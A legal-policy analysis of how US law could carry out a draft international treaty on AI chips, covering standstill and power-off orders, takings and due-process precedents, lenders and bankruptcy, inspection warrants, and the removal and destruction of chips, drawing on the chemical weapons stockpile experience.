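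An order to power off one firm's chips depends on a finding about that firm, so the firm has a better claim to a hearing. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake, how far extra procedures would reduce that risk, and the cost and other burdens to the government. It ruled against him, partly because such decisions usually rested on medical reports and he could recover the money if he won later.

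Under the same test, the firm would have little chance of getting a hearing before a sales ban if the ban was based on the firm's own count of its chips. The power-off order requires a harder technical judgement, and winning later would not bring back customers who had left, so the government would have to show that waiting for a hearing was dangerous.

*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) shows when officials can seize property before warning its owner. Puerto Rico had seized a yacht after finding marijuana on it. The leasing company that owned it knew nothing about the drugs and received no warning. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure, partly because someone could have moved, hidden or destroyed the yacht after a warning. A few servers could also be moved, hidden or destroyed if officials gave warning.

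The owner of a large data centre has a better argument for an earlier hearing. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court said that the government should normally hold a hearing before it seizes a house, because a house cannot disappear. It added that officials could prevent a sale by milder means, such as a restraining order. That reasoning supports a freeze on selling chips, but it also lets the owner argue that thousands of installed chips cannot be removed quickly. The government's best answer is that the three-hour training run does not require moving any chips.

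The closest precedent for shutting down a working business is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had let federal inspectors stop mining immediately if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The Court upheld this power because the law set reasonably specific standards and gave mine operators a quick way to object. An operator could ask for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days, and a closure order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. The deadlines in the chip clause copy this scheme.

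A hearing that comes too late may be worthless. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension began, because otherwise he might serve the whole penalty before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The firm could make the same complaint if its hearing came on day 89 of a 90-day shutdown.

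### Why a freeze is harder to attack than removal

The firm could also argue that the government has taken its property and must pay for it. That argument is stronger if officials carry the servers away, because courts usually require payment when the government physically takes possession. A freeze leaves the servers with the firm but limits their use, and courts normally judge such limits by the factors in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which include the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

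A freeze that bans only sales is fairly safe from a takings claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even if the owners had acquired them before the ban. The owners could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. The 64-chip firm could likewise keep earning money from its chips during such a freeze.

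A ban on all use is riskier, and the risk grows the longer it lasts. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned two consecutive bans on building around Lake Tahoe, which together lasted 32 months while planners wrote new rules. The Court rejected the landowners' argument that any temporary ban on all use was automatically a taking. It treated length as one factor among several, but suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

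One year is a generous limit for chips because, unlike land around a lake, they become obsolete. Some lenders value chips over only three to four years, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*, although Nvidia says they can earn money for up to a decade. By the lenders' estimate, a 90-day shutdown would use up 6 to 8 percent of a chip's working life, and one as long as the Tahoe bans would use up at least two thirds.

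The lost income would also mount quickly. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives an example in which customers pay $3.25 per chip per hour. At that price, the 64-chip firm would lose about $450,000 in 90 days and $1.8 million in a year, nearly the price of its chips. Under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), if a freeze amounts to a taking, the government owes compensation for the time it was in force, even if the government later lifts it.

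A government that cannot relocate small clusters until year two should therefore keep the milder restrictions in place and use power-off orders only for short periods.

### The firm's lease, customers and loan

The firm must keep paying rent for its hall during the freeze. If the lease ends on day 60, the firm needs to apply by day 46 to move the servers. The authority should have storage ready by the time the lease ends, because a landlord forced to keep the servers longer could claim that the government had taken space in the building.

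Some companies also lease chips. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* reports that SpaceX has agreed to a five-year "hell-or-high-water" lease, under which it must pay even if its chips break or become obsolete. During a freeze, a company with such a lease would probably have to keep paying for chips it could not use, which would give it a strong reason to sue.

Most of the 64-chip firm's customers could continue as before if they only ran existing models. A power-off order would stop their service, and they might then cancel or refuse to pay. The customers would probably have no claim against the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, so a buyer didn't get the steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. The Supreme Court held that the government had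 frustrated the buyer's contract but had not taken it. The statute should at least let customers copy their data before a shutdown.

*CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the filed contracts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Specific customer contracts secure the company's loans, and customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. If the 64-chip firm's loan worked the same way, a power-off order could let its customers stop paying and cause a default, and the freeze would then stop the lender from selling the chips.

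Lenders might nevertheless welcome the ban on movement. SpaceX's lenders tried to bar it from sending their collateral into orbit, where they could not recover it, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*. Lenders would object more to losing the right to sell or run the chips after a default. McNulty notes that under a 2025 loan to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, lenders can take over its Colossus data centre and rent it to others. A chip statute could preserve some of that right by letting a lender replace the operator while the chips stay where they are.

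Congress can delay a lender's remedies within limits. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let bankrupt farmers keep mortgaged land for five years and buy it at an appraised price. Congress then passed a new law that limited the stay to three years, let judges shorten it, and preserved the lender's right to a public sale. The Court upheld that law in 1937. A chip statute could similarly bar lenders for 120 days from treating the freeze itself as a default, as long as it preserved their claim on the chips.

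Lenders also need notice, since an order can reduce the value of their security. The authority may have to notify several lenders for one cluster. TNW's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned of "the same asset being pledged multiple times".

### How much money depends on the chips

Lending against chips has grown large enough for a national freeze to affect credit markets. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets. A financing vehicle created in June 2026 was meant to raise another $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, an AI developer. SpaceX's financing package is worth $43 billion.

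These figures do not give a reliable total. A company may have drawn much less than its loan's limit. CoreWeave had drawn about $4.6 billion of one $8.5 billion loan by the end of September 2026, according to Trading Center's *Meta e CoreWeave, in preparazione un prestito da 4,5 miliardi secondo Bloomberg*. The first chips in the SpaceX deal are not due until January 2027, according to World Journal's *SpaceX發債320億美元買Nvidia晶片 銀行先設防*. Nvidia has also announced a $500 billion financing plan with Wall Street firms, but the firms had raised no money under it as of August, according to Mint's *Why Wall Street and Nvidia are building an exotic money pipeline*.

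A long shutdown could therefore cause many defaults at once. Hepp warns that if several large AI developers failed to pay, lenders might sell so many used chips that the price would fall. A ban on sales would delay the fall in price, but it would also leave lenders without the cash from those sales. The government could avoid much of the problem by monitoring the largest data centres first and letting them keep running permitted work.

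### If the owner goes bankrupt

Some chip owners may fail even without a treaty. In late November 2026, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. A government ban can also contribute to a failure. When the Bitcoin miner Poolin filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey, it blamed volatile prices and China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*.

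If the 64-chip firm filed for bankruptcy, an automatic stay would freeze most claims against it. This would help the authority by stopping the lender from seizing the servers. But the firm might argue that the stay also blocked the standstill order, because the order controlled its property.

Section 603, the bankruptcy clause in the 1998 Act, greatly weakens that argument. Bankruptcy law already had exceptions for government actions to enforce regulations. Section 603 extended them to actions that take possession or control of a bankrupt company's property, and let the chemical treaty's organisation use them too. The wording covers American regulators in general, so a chip authority could rely on it, but Congress would have to add the chip treaty's technical body by name.

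The exception does not let the government collect a money judgment ahead of other creditors. The authority could keep the firm's servers sealed, but it would have to wait with the other creditors for any late-declaration charges. It should also avoid using its control of the chips to collect those charges. In *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003), the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law barred the Federal Communications Commission from cancelling a bankrupt company's radio licences over missed payments for them. The ruling came more than four years after the company filed for bankruptcy.

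Two gaps remain. Section 603 refers to "an action or proceeding", and a lender could argue that a freeze imposed directly by statute is neither. A bankruptcy judge can also approve a sale free of other parties' interests in the property, so a buyer might claim that the freeze no longer applied. Congress could address both problems:

> For the purposes of section 362(b)(4) of title 11, United States Code, any step to enforce a standstill under this Act is a proceeding to enforce police and regulatory power. The standstill binds a bankruptcy trustee, a secured lender and any later owner, including a buyer in a sale under section 363 of that title.

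## Inspections and warrants

Seals and meters help only if someone can enter the 64-chip firm's hall to check them. The hall is private property, and under the draft agreement the inspector might be foreign. Title III of the 1998 Act deals with the same problem at chemical plants. The owner may refuse entry, and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant.

### A routine inspection, step by step

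A routine inspection starts when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical treaty, tells the State Department which plant it wants to visit. The department must send written notice to the owner and the person in charge of the site within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice includes the OPCW's reason for choosing the site and the inspectors' names. Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the owner then has four hours to agree. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and refusing is not an offence.

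After a refusal, the government needs an administrative warrant, a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection. The proceedings are normally ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only the government. Officials submit an affidavit (a sworn statement) showing that:

- the treaty is in force for the United States
- the plant must file reports and is open to routine inspection
- the visit has a purpose that the Act allows, such as checking a declaration
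- the OPCW followed the treaty's procedure for selecting sites, which for the less dangerous chemicals is a weighted random draw
- the visit stays within the limits on the number and length of inspections.

The affidavit must also list the areas and documents that inspectors want to see. It need not show that anyone suspects the owner of wrongdoing. If the affidavit is complete, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725*.

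An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join, so the owner need not worry that a treaty inspection will also be used to check for pollution. The Act also bars inspectors from seeing pricing, personnel and research data unless the treaty requires access to them. An owner who blocks an authorised inspection can face fines or prosecution.

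Congress could copy most of this procedure for chips, but the exclusion of research data would be a problem. Scher and colleagues' text requires states to report the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations, and a company would call both research data. The statute should expressly include the code and data from these runs.

A chip statute should also specify who can consent to an inspection. The 1998 Act accepts consent from the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the premises, so a landlord might admit inspectors to the 64-chip firm's hall over the firm's objection. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected evidence police found after a landlord let them search a tenant's house. The statute should require consent from whoever controls the locked racks.

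### Why the Constitution requires a judge

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to admit housing inspectors without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he could insist on one, but that the city did not need evidence against him in particular to get it. The city needed only reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as the time since the last inspection. The affidavit in the 1998 Act follows this model.

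*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same principle to workplaces. An Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector in September 1975, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour 32 months later because the statute allowed inspections without a warrant. A chip statute with a warrant procedure from the start would avoid that dispute.

The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicles under a three-part test. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

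The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made it a crime for hotels to refuse police an immediate look at their guest registers, because the rule gave hotel owners no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

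Data centres are not on that list, but the government could rely on *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld mine inspections without warrants. The Court reasoned that a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could qualify for such inspections without a long history of regulation. The government would still have to show why it could not wait for a warrant, and it could plausibly do so only for clusters that could finish a forbidden run within hours. Congress should therefore provide a warrant procedure for every owner and allow warrantless entry only at the largest sites. Inspectors would still need a warrant to enter the home of a researcher who kept 24 chips there.

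*Patel* also affects demands for records, such as a data-centre host's list of customers. The statute should let the host object to a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. If officials reasonably suspect tampering, *Patel* suggests that they may guard the records until the objection is heard.

### Challenge inspections

A state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including a site that does not have to file declarations. If the owner of an American site refuses, the 1998 Act requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant. To get one, the government must show probable cause to believe that somebody has violated the Act and describe precisely what it wants to search. According to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, Commerce helps the Justice Department seek the warrant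 if the owner has not agreed within four hours.

The Constitution may not require this stricter standard. In *Barlow's*, the Court said that specific evidence of a violation could support an administrative warrant without meeting the criminal standard. But in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a house fire, it required a criminal warrant when the main aim of a search was to find evidence of a crime. A chip statute could therefore use administrative warrants for challenge inspections whose main aim was to check compliance with the treaty. Such warrants would help when a foreign government had satellite images of a suspicious building but was unwilling to reveal its other sources.

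Owners could fairly object that a rival power might use weak evidence to get inside an American company. The draft agreement gives owners some protection, because the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus and the United States has a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council.

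Both treaties also set deadlines for access. The chemical treaty's deadlines are in the BIS rules and the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The table assumes that officials take the full six hours to notify the owner of a routine inspection and give immediate notice of a challenge inspection.

| Inspection | Minimum notice and latest access | Owner must answer by | Time left for a warrant |
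|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, most dangerous chemicals | Inspectors land after 24 hours | Hour 10 | 14 hours before they land |
| Routine, least dangerous chemicals | Inspectors reach the plant after 120 hours | Hour 10 | 110 hours |
| Challenge, declared chemical plant | Inspectors land after 12 hours and enter within 27 more | Hour 4 | 35 hours |
| Challenge, undeclared site | Inspectors land after 12 hours and enter within 108 more | Hour 4 | 116 hours |
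| Challenge, draft agreement | Inspectors enter within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Hour 4 | 20 hours |

Even 20 hours should be enough to get a warrant, because federal judges can issue warrants by telephone or email. Australia's chemical weapons statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014) also provides for telephone warrants. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, so nobody has tested its deadlines in practice.

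A judge's refusal to issue a warrant is a bigger problem than a delay. In a challenge inspection, the chemical treaty requires "the greatest degree of access" but takes account of constitutional limits on searches. If a judge found the evidence too weak, the United States would have to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, but it would not automatically be in breach. It has less freedom to limit access in routine inspections. The treaty text on Acts Online lets a state manage inspectors' access at ordinary chemical plants, but the rules are stricter for plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

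Article X of the draft agreement requires access within 24 hours and makes no allowance for constitutional limits, so a judge's refusal to issue a warrant could put the United States in breach. Negotiators could add an allowance worded like the chemical treaty's. The government could also get the warrant before it votes in the Executive Council, because the 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection. This would work only if Congress dropped the 1998 Act's requirement to seek consent first, since the request would give a firm with 64 chips time to move its servers.

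Article X also lets officials from a member state inspect "any people or vehicles leaving the site" during those 24 hours. A Chinese official could search an American technician on her way home. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts departing staff and their personal cars, and a chip treaty should exempt them too unless a judge has authorised the search.

### How the nuclear law differs

The 2006 Act also lets owners refuse entry without giving a reason. If they refuse, officials can seek an administrative warrant. Commerce's rules, outlined in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 784*, include a section on obtaining consent or warrants. The Act has no separate procedure for challenge inspections, so it does not require a criminal warrant even when the IAEA wants to resolve a doubt about a particular place.

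The 2006 Act also makes an exception for urgent visits. When IAEA inspectors are already at a site, they may ask to see another part of it at two hours' notice or less. Officials may then enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment allows. This could be useful when inspectors in one hall of a data centre want to see the next, but the courts would have to decide when such an entry is lawful.

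The Protocol's national security exclusion covers activities of "direct national security significance" and the places and information associated with them. It is narrower than the president's power under the 1998 Act.

### Three restrictions to copy with care

The 1998 Act limits routine inspections of plants handling the less dangerous chemicals to 20 a year nationwide. BIS attributes the cap to the treaty, but Congress also wrote it into the requirements for the warrant affidavit, so a judge would have to refuse a warrant for the 21st inspection. The arms-control objection is that once inspectors have used up the quota, operators of the remaining plants know they won't face a routine inspection until January. Companies can reply that inspections disrupt production and expose trade secrets, and that these plants pose less risk.

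That reply is weaker for data centres, whose owners can start a forbidden run at any time. The draft agreement limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the Executive Council changes the number, but it does not cap routine visits. A chip statute should also apply the limit only to challenge inspections, because if the United States had 1,000 declared clusters, 20 visits a year would reach each one about once in 50 years.

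The Act also bans sending samples to foreign laboratories. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the OPCW's network of designated laboratories for independent testing, but under the ban, laboratories abroad cannot test American samples. A government that already suspected the United States might not believe a clean result from an American laboratory, and other countries could copy the ban. But testing a sample can reveal a valuable formula. When the State Department wrote its rule on samples, all the respondents wanted testing done on site where possible, according to the text on vLex.

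The argument for a ban is stronger for AI because the equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a trained model. Anyone who obtained the copy could use the model, and the technical body would have to share it with China. Article IV forbids inspectors from removing data from a training facility, but it requires states to give the technical body copies of monitored models on request. A statute could reconcile these rules by requiring that the copies stay in a secure room in the United States, where international staff could test them. Inspectors could take away a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents.

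The president's power under section 307 to refuse inspections is the most dangerous of the three to copy. It covers "any facility" and does not require the president to offer an alternative. Critics point out that a government with something to hide could also cite national security. Defenders can reply that some buildings contain real military secrets, which an inspector could take back to their own country.

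The chemical treaty protects such secrets through managed access, which lets a state cover equipment or log off computers during an inspection. Those measures work at a chemical plant, where the computers are usually incidental, but in a data centre they could hide what inspectors came to check. Article VII offers a better solution by allowing more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Congress could let the president choose those methods rather than refuse an inspection. The American veto makes section 307 unnecessary for challenge inspections.

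### When monitoring never stops

Article VII requires continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, cameras and power meters. Requiring a separate notice and warrant for each visit would be unworkable. *General Provisions* helps a little, since it lets one notice cover every entry during an inspection. But a site's agreement with the OPCW cannot limit the owner's right to withhold consent, so under the same rule a chip owner could agree to cameras and later refuse them.

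The chemical treaty offers little practical experience of monitoring with instruments. It allows such monitoring at plants that make the most dangerous chemicals, but BIS says it is "not anticipated" at the plants BIS regulates. The treaty text published by FAS requires model site agreements to allow for future technology, and a similar requirement would suit a treaty on chips.

Scher and colleagues point to domestic precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. In both industries, companies need federal approval to operate and know that inspection comes with it. A chip statute could use a similar permit:

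> No person may operate a covered chip cluster without a permit from the national authority. The permit holder shall admit authorised monitors at all times and shall not interfere with their instruments. If the holder refuses, monitors may enter by force only with a warrant, but the authority may order the chips powered off until monitoring resumes. A judge may issue a warrant covering all monitoring of the cluster for up to 90 days, and may renew it.

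The ban on forced entry follows the mining law in *Dewey*, which required officials to go to court if a mine owner refused to admit them. The power-off order matches Article VII. Inspectors must still confirm that the chips are off, so the government would need the warrant even after the owner complied. Courts already authorise continuous surveillance for limited periods. For example, a federal wiretap order can last 30 days, and a judge can extend it.

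The 64-chip firm bought its servers before anyone needed a permit, so it could argue more strongly than a new buyer that it never agreed to give up its Fourth Amendment rights. The 1998 Act also forbids the government from requiring anyone to waive constitutional rights in return for a federal contract or benefit. If Congress copied that section, it would have to specify that an operating permit is not such a benefit. If a court rejected the permit condition, the government could still seek the 90-day warrant.

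## Removing and destroying chips, and the permits that can stop it

Inspectors can enter the 64-chip firm's hall with a warrant or under an operating permit. Consolidation also requires removing the servers, and the 1998 Act has no procedure for taking equipment from a lawful owner. Drafters could adapt the procedure in Britain's chemical weapons law. The best evidence on delay comes from the US Army's chemical stockpile. Destroying it took almost 38 years, and judges caused very little of the delay.

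### The duty to deliver

The statute has to specify who hands over the chips, to whom, where and when. One version would be:

> The owner of a covered chip cluster, and any person who controls the place where it stands, shall make its chips ready for collection on the date stated in a removal order. The order shall name the carrier and the receiving site. The national authority shall send the order to the owner, the landlord and any secured lender at least 30 days before collection. It shall not order removal from a site that it has approved for monitoring. The United States bears the risk of loss or damage from the time the carrier signs for the chips until the owner gets them back. The owner keeps title until the United States buys the chips or a court orders their forfeiture.

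The duty covers the landlord as well as the firm because either could block access to the servers. The 30-day period leaves time for the treaty's 14-day transfer notice. A government carrier collects the servers because a firm that transported them itself could let one go missing on the way and blame the driver.

The clause separates title from risk. The firm keeps title, so its lender keeps its security and the government can remove the servers before agreeing on a price. The government should bear the risk of loss because the firm cannot protect servers in someone else's building, and ordinary property insurance usually excludes government seizure.

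New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* transfers title much earlier. A weapon that someone makes or keeps illegally is forfeit to the Crown, and the minister decides how to dispose of it. That suits poison gas, because no one else can lawfully own it. If the same rule applied to chips, a lender could lose its security because the borrower had missed a deadline.

Article V of the draft agreement lets the treaty's technical body demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held each chip at every stage. At the 64-chip firm, technicians would test the servers in front of the carrier, so that nobody could later dispute which chips were already faulty. They would take out the storage drives, which hold customers' data and are not AI chips. The carrier would record 64 serial numbers and seal the crates. Staff at the receiving site would check the seals and numbers before signing.

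The firm's chips might have to move twice, because the technical body can tell a country to use fewer sites. Article V also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to each site within 12 hours. The authority should choose receiving sites that already meet that test.

### One deadline or several

A single deadline of 120 days is easy to explain and treats every owner alike. It also makes them all compete for the same trucks and rack space and gives them reason to sue in the same month. If each stage has its own order, an injunction won by small owners need not delay the removal of chips from large ones.

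Scher and colleagues offer two staged schedules. In their commentary, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents have 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 have another 30. The schedule in their appendix is faster, and its deadlines closely follow the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring begins | Time the smallest would need for a forbidden run | Time the largest would need |
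|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 0.1 days, with 100,000 chips |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

The schedule works much less well for the largest cluster in each group. An owner with 9,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about a day and a half, before monitoring began on day 10. The 64-chip firm could finish about four such runs in two years. Staging is therefore safe only if a standstill order limits training while owners wait.

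Even so, staging is the better choice. Scher and colleagues estimate that a small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, and most of those facilities can stay where they are. The firm's removal date would also be late enough for a court to hear its objections first. The statute should set the latest date for each group and let the authority make it earlier but not later, since gun owners in Canada learned from repeated amnesties to wait for the next extension.

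### The British power to remove and destroy

The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets officials take an object from a private holder and destroy it without a conviction. A minister who has reasonable cause to believe an object is a chemical weapon can send officials to search for it, with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. They may make the object safe and take it away. If removal is impracticable, they attach a warning and leave it in place.

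Two six-month periods follow. In the first, the minister must notify the last holder, and anyone else whose interest the destruction would harm, that he proposes to destroy the object. They may object in writing. He may order destruction only in the second period, after considering any objections. If he has not authorised the destruction of a removed object by the end of the second period, he must return it.

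The Act also covers equipment for making chemical weapons. The minister can order the owner to destroy or alter it by a certain date. If the owner does nothing, officials with a magistrate's warrant can enter by force and do so themselves.

Much of this procedure would suit chips. It gives lenders a hearing, allows destruction on site and stops officials from storing property indefinitely without a decision. The option to alter equipment would let an owner remove the fast links between servers and keep the rest.

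The British rules on charges and compensation would not suit chips. An object is not a chemical weapon if its holder intends only permitted uses, so the Act is aimed at property that nobody may lawfully keep. The minister can therefore charge the last holder for removal and destruction. Only someone with an interest in the object who received no notice can claim compensation, and the court must refuse it if the object would have been destroyed anyway. The part of the Act on premises for producing chemical weapons also lets people who received no notice claim for equipment and buildings. The 64-chip firm bought its servers legally, so an American statute would have to provide for compensating it.

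### Destroying a chip and proving it

The draft agreement leaves the methods of destruction to an annex. A statute should define the result and let the authority approve the methods, as the British Act does. Under that Act, a toxic chemical counts as destroyed once it is "permanently prevented" from being used for anything except permitted purposes. A chip would similarly count as destroyed once nobody can make it compute again or reuse its memory. A software lock would not meet this test because someone might undo it. Shredding would, and shredding an H100 would also destroy its memory, which is in the same package as the processor.

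Each certificate should record the serial number, method, date, place and witnesses. The easiest fraud would be to put a working chip's label on a broken chip, shred the broken chip and keep the working one. If the chip presented for destruction works, inspectors can prevent this by reading its electronic identity first. They often cannot read the identity of a broken chip, so they should compare broken chips with the owner's repair records. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners less reason to have them repaired in secret.

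The owner needs the certificate as much as the treaty organisation does. Without it, the owner would have to keep declaring a chip that no longer existed, and its lender might accuse it of having sold the chip.

### If the treaty ends

The draft agreement has no end date. If it collapsed, owners would have a strong claim to get their chips back. If the United States withdrew, which it could do on 12 months' notice, it would have to send its covered clusters abroad or disable them under the supervision of the other members.

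The British timetable would be dangerous in a withdrawal. Officials would spend the first six months of the notice period hearing objections, which would leave six months to export or destroy every covered cluster in the country. Chips still awaiting a decision after a year would then go back to their owners just as the United States was supposed to have none. A clause could deal with both cases:

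> If the Agreement ends for all Parties, the national authority shall return stored chips within 180 days at public expense, unless the owner declines them. If the United States gives notice of withdrawal, the authority shall within 30 days tell each owner and secured lender whether it proposes to export or destroy the chips. It shall consider objections made within the following 60 days and decide within 30 days after that.

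This leaves about eight months for the physical work. The first sentence is dangerous because the treaty's collapse might start a race to build superintelligence, and the government would be returning chips just as the race began. The 180 days give Congress time to pass a new law if it wants to prevent that. The right of return would be worth little to many owners, since their chips would be nearly obsolete after four years in a warehouse.

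### The chemical stockpile's missed deadlines

In November 1985, Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the country's existing chemical weapons. It first linked this work to the purchase of a new generation of chemical weapons, but dropped that link in 1992. The amendment notes in govinfo's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* record the changes to the deadline for destroying the stockpile.

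| Deadline | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 1994 | Congress, 1985 | Congress replaced it in 1988 |
| April 30, 1997 | Congress, 1988 | Congress replaced it in 1991 |
| July 31, 1999 | Congress, 1991 | Congress replaced it in 1992 |
| December 31, 2004 | Congress, 1992 | The Army missed it |
| April 29, 2007 | Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States obtained a five-year extension in 2006 |
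| April 29, 2012 | The extension | The Army missed it, with nearly 90 percent of the weapons destroyed |
| December 31, 2017 | Congress, 2007 | Congress replaced it in 2015 |
| December 31, 2023 | Congress, 2015 | The Army finished on July 7, 2023 |

Congress postponed each of the first three deadlines years in advance. The treaty's deadlines of 2007 and 2012 were no more realistic. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* calls them "severe underestimates" of the time and effort that safe destruction would take. In April 2006, the Defense Secretary told Congress that the United States would miss even the 2012 deadline, an extension it had requested that same year.

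The first budget was $1.4 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises laws, puts the final cost at about $42 billion, or 30 times the first budget without adjusting for inflation. Officials expected closing the last plants to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion. It isn't clear whether the $42 billion includes that.

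### What the lawsuits achieved

Most of the suits relied on environmental law, especially the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them.

| Site and lawsuit | What the challengers wanted | Result | Delay from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll: *Greenpeace v. Stone*, 1990–91 | To stop shipments from Germany | The court refused an injunction | Weeks at most |
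| Utah: *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army*, from 1996 | To stop the incinerator from starting | The court refused an injunction in August 1996 | None, since burning began that month |
| Alabama: suits there and in Washington, from 2002 | To stop incineration | A judge refused an emergency order in August 2003 | Days at most |
| Oregon: suits in state court, from the late 1990s | To overturn the state permit | The plant burned its stock from 2004 to 2011 while litigation continued | No long stoppage |
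| Indiana: *Sierra Club v. Gates*, from 2007 | To stop trucks taking treated nerve-agent waste to Texas | The court refused an injunction | About two months, while the Army paused shipments voluntarily |

In the summer of 1990, Greenpeace and two native Hawaiian groups asked a federal judge to block a shipment of weapons from West Germany. The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Judge Asked to Block Weapon Transfer* reported that the Army assured the judge no weapons would leave before September 10. In *Greenpeace USA v. Stone* (1990), the judge refused to block the shipment. He was unwilling to apply NEPA to the movement of weapons through West Germany, partly because the President had agreed with an ally to remove them.

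An appeals panel also refused emergency relief, and the weapons reached Johnston Atoll before the parties had finished filing their arguments, according to the opinion on Justia. The Ninth Circuit then dismissed the appeal because it could no longer stop a completed shipment. The groups could still challenge the incineration itself, as ELR's *Greenpeace, U.S.A. v. Stone* (1991) notes. The government would gain a similar advantage by moving the 64-chip firm's servers before an appeal, although a court could order it to bring them back.

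In the Utah case, the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a Kentucky-based coalition, argued among other things that the incinerator would break a ban on discharging chemical warfare agents into water. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in 1997 because the smoke went into the air.

Courts may be more of a threat to a chip programme than these results suggest. The challengers were neighbours and campaigners, and the Army owned the weapons and could argue that ageing weapons were dangerous to leave in place. The firm with 64 chips would be defending its own property, which is dangerous only if someone misuses it. A lawsuit can also slow a programme without an injunction, because officials may take longer over a study they expect a judge to read.

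### Where the time went

Engineering problems caused some of the delay. In September 1989 the Johnston Atoll incinerator was due to start within six months at a cost of $240 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Plan to Incinerate Chemical-Arms Stocks Rouses Opposition*. By the time trial burning began in June 1990, the cost had risen to $340 million, and the plant then ran for only 24 percent of the expected time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Danger Is Constant Companion on Atoll*. Conveyor belts broke repeatedly, and six false contamination alarms sounded throughout the complex.

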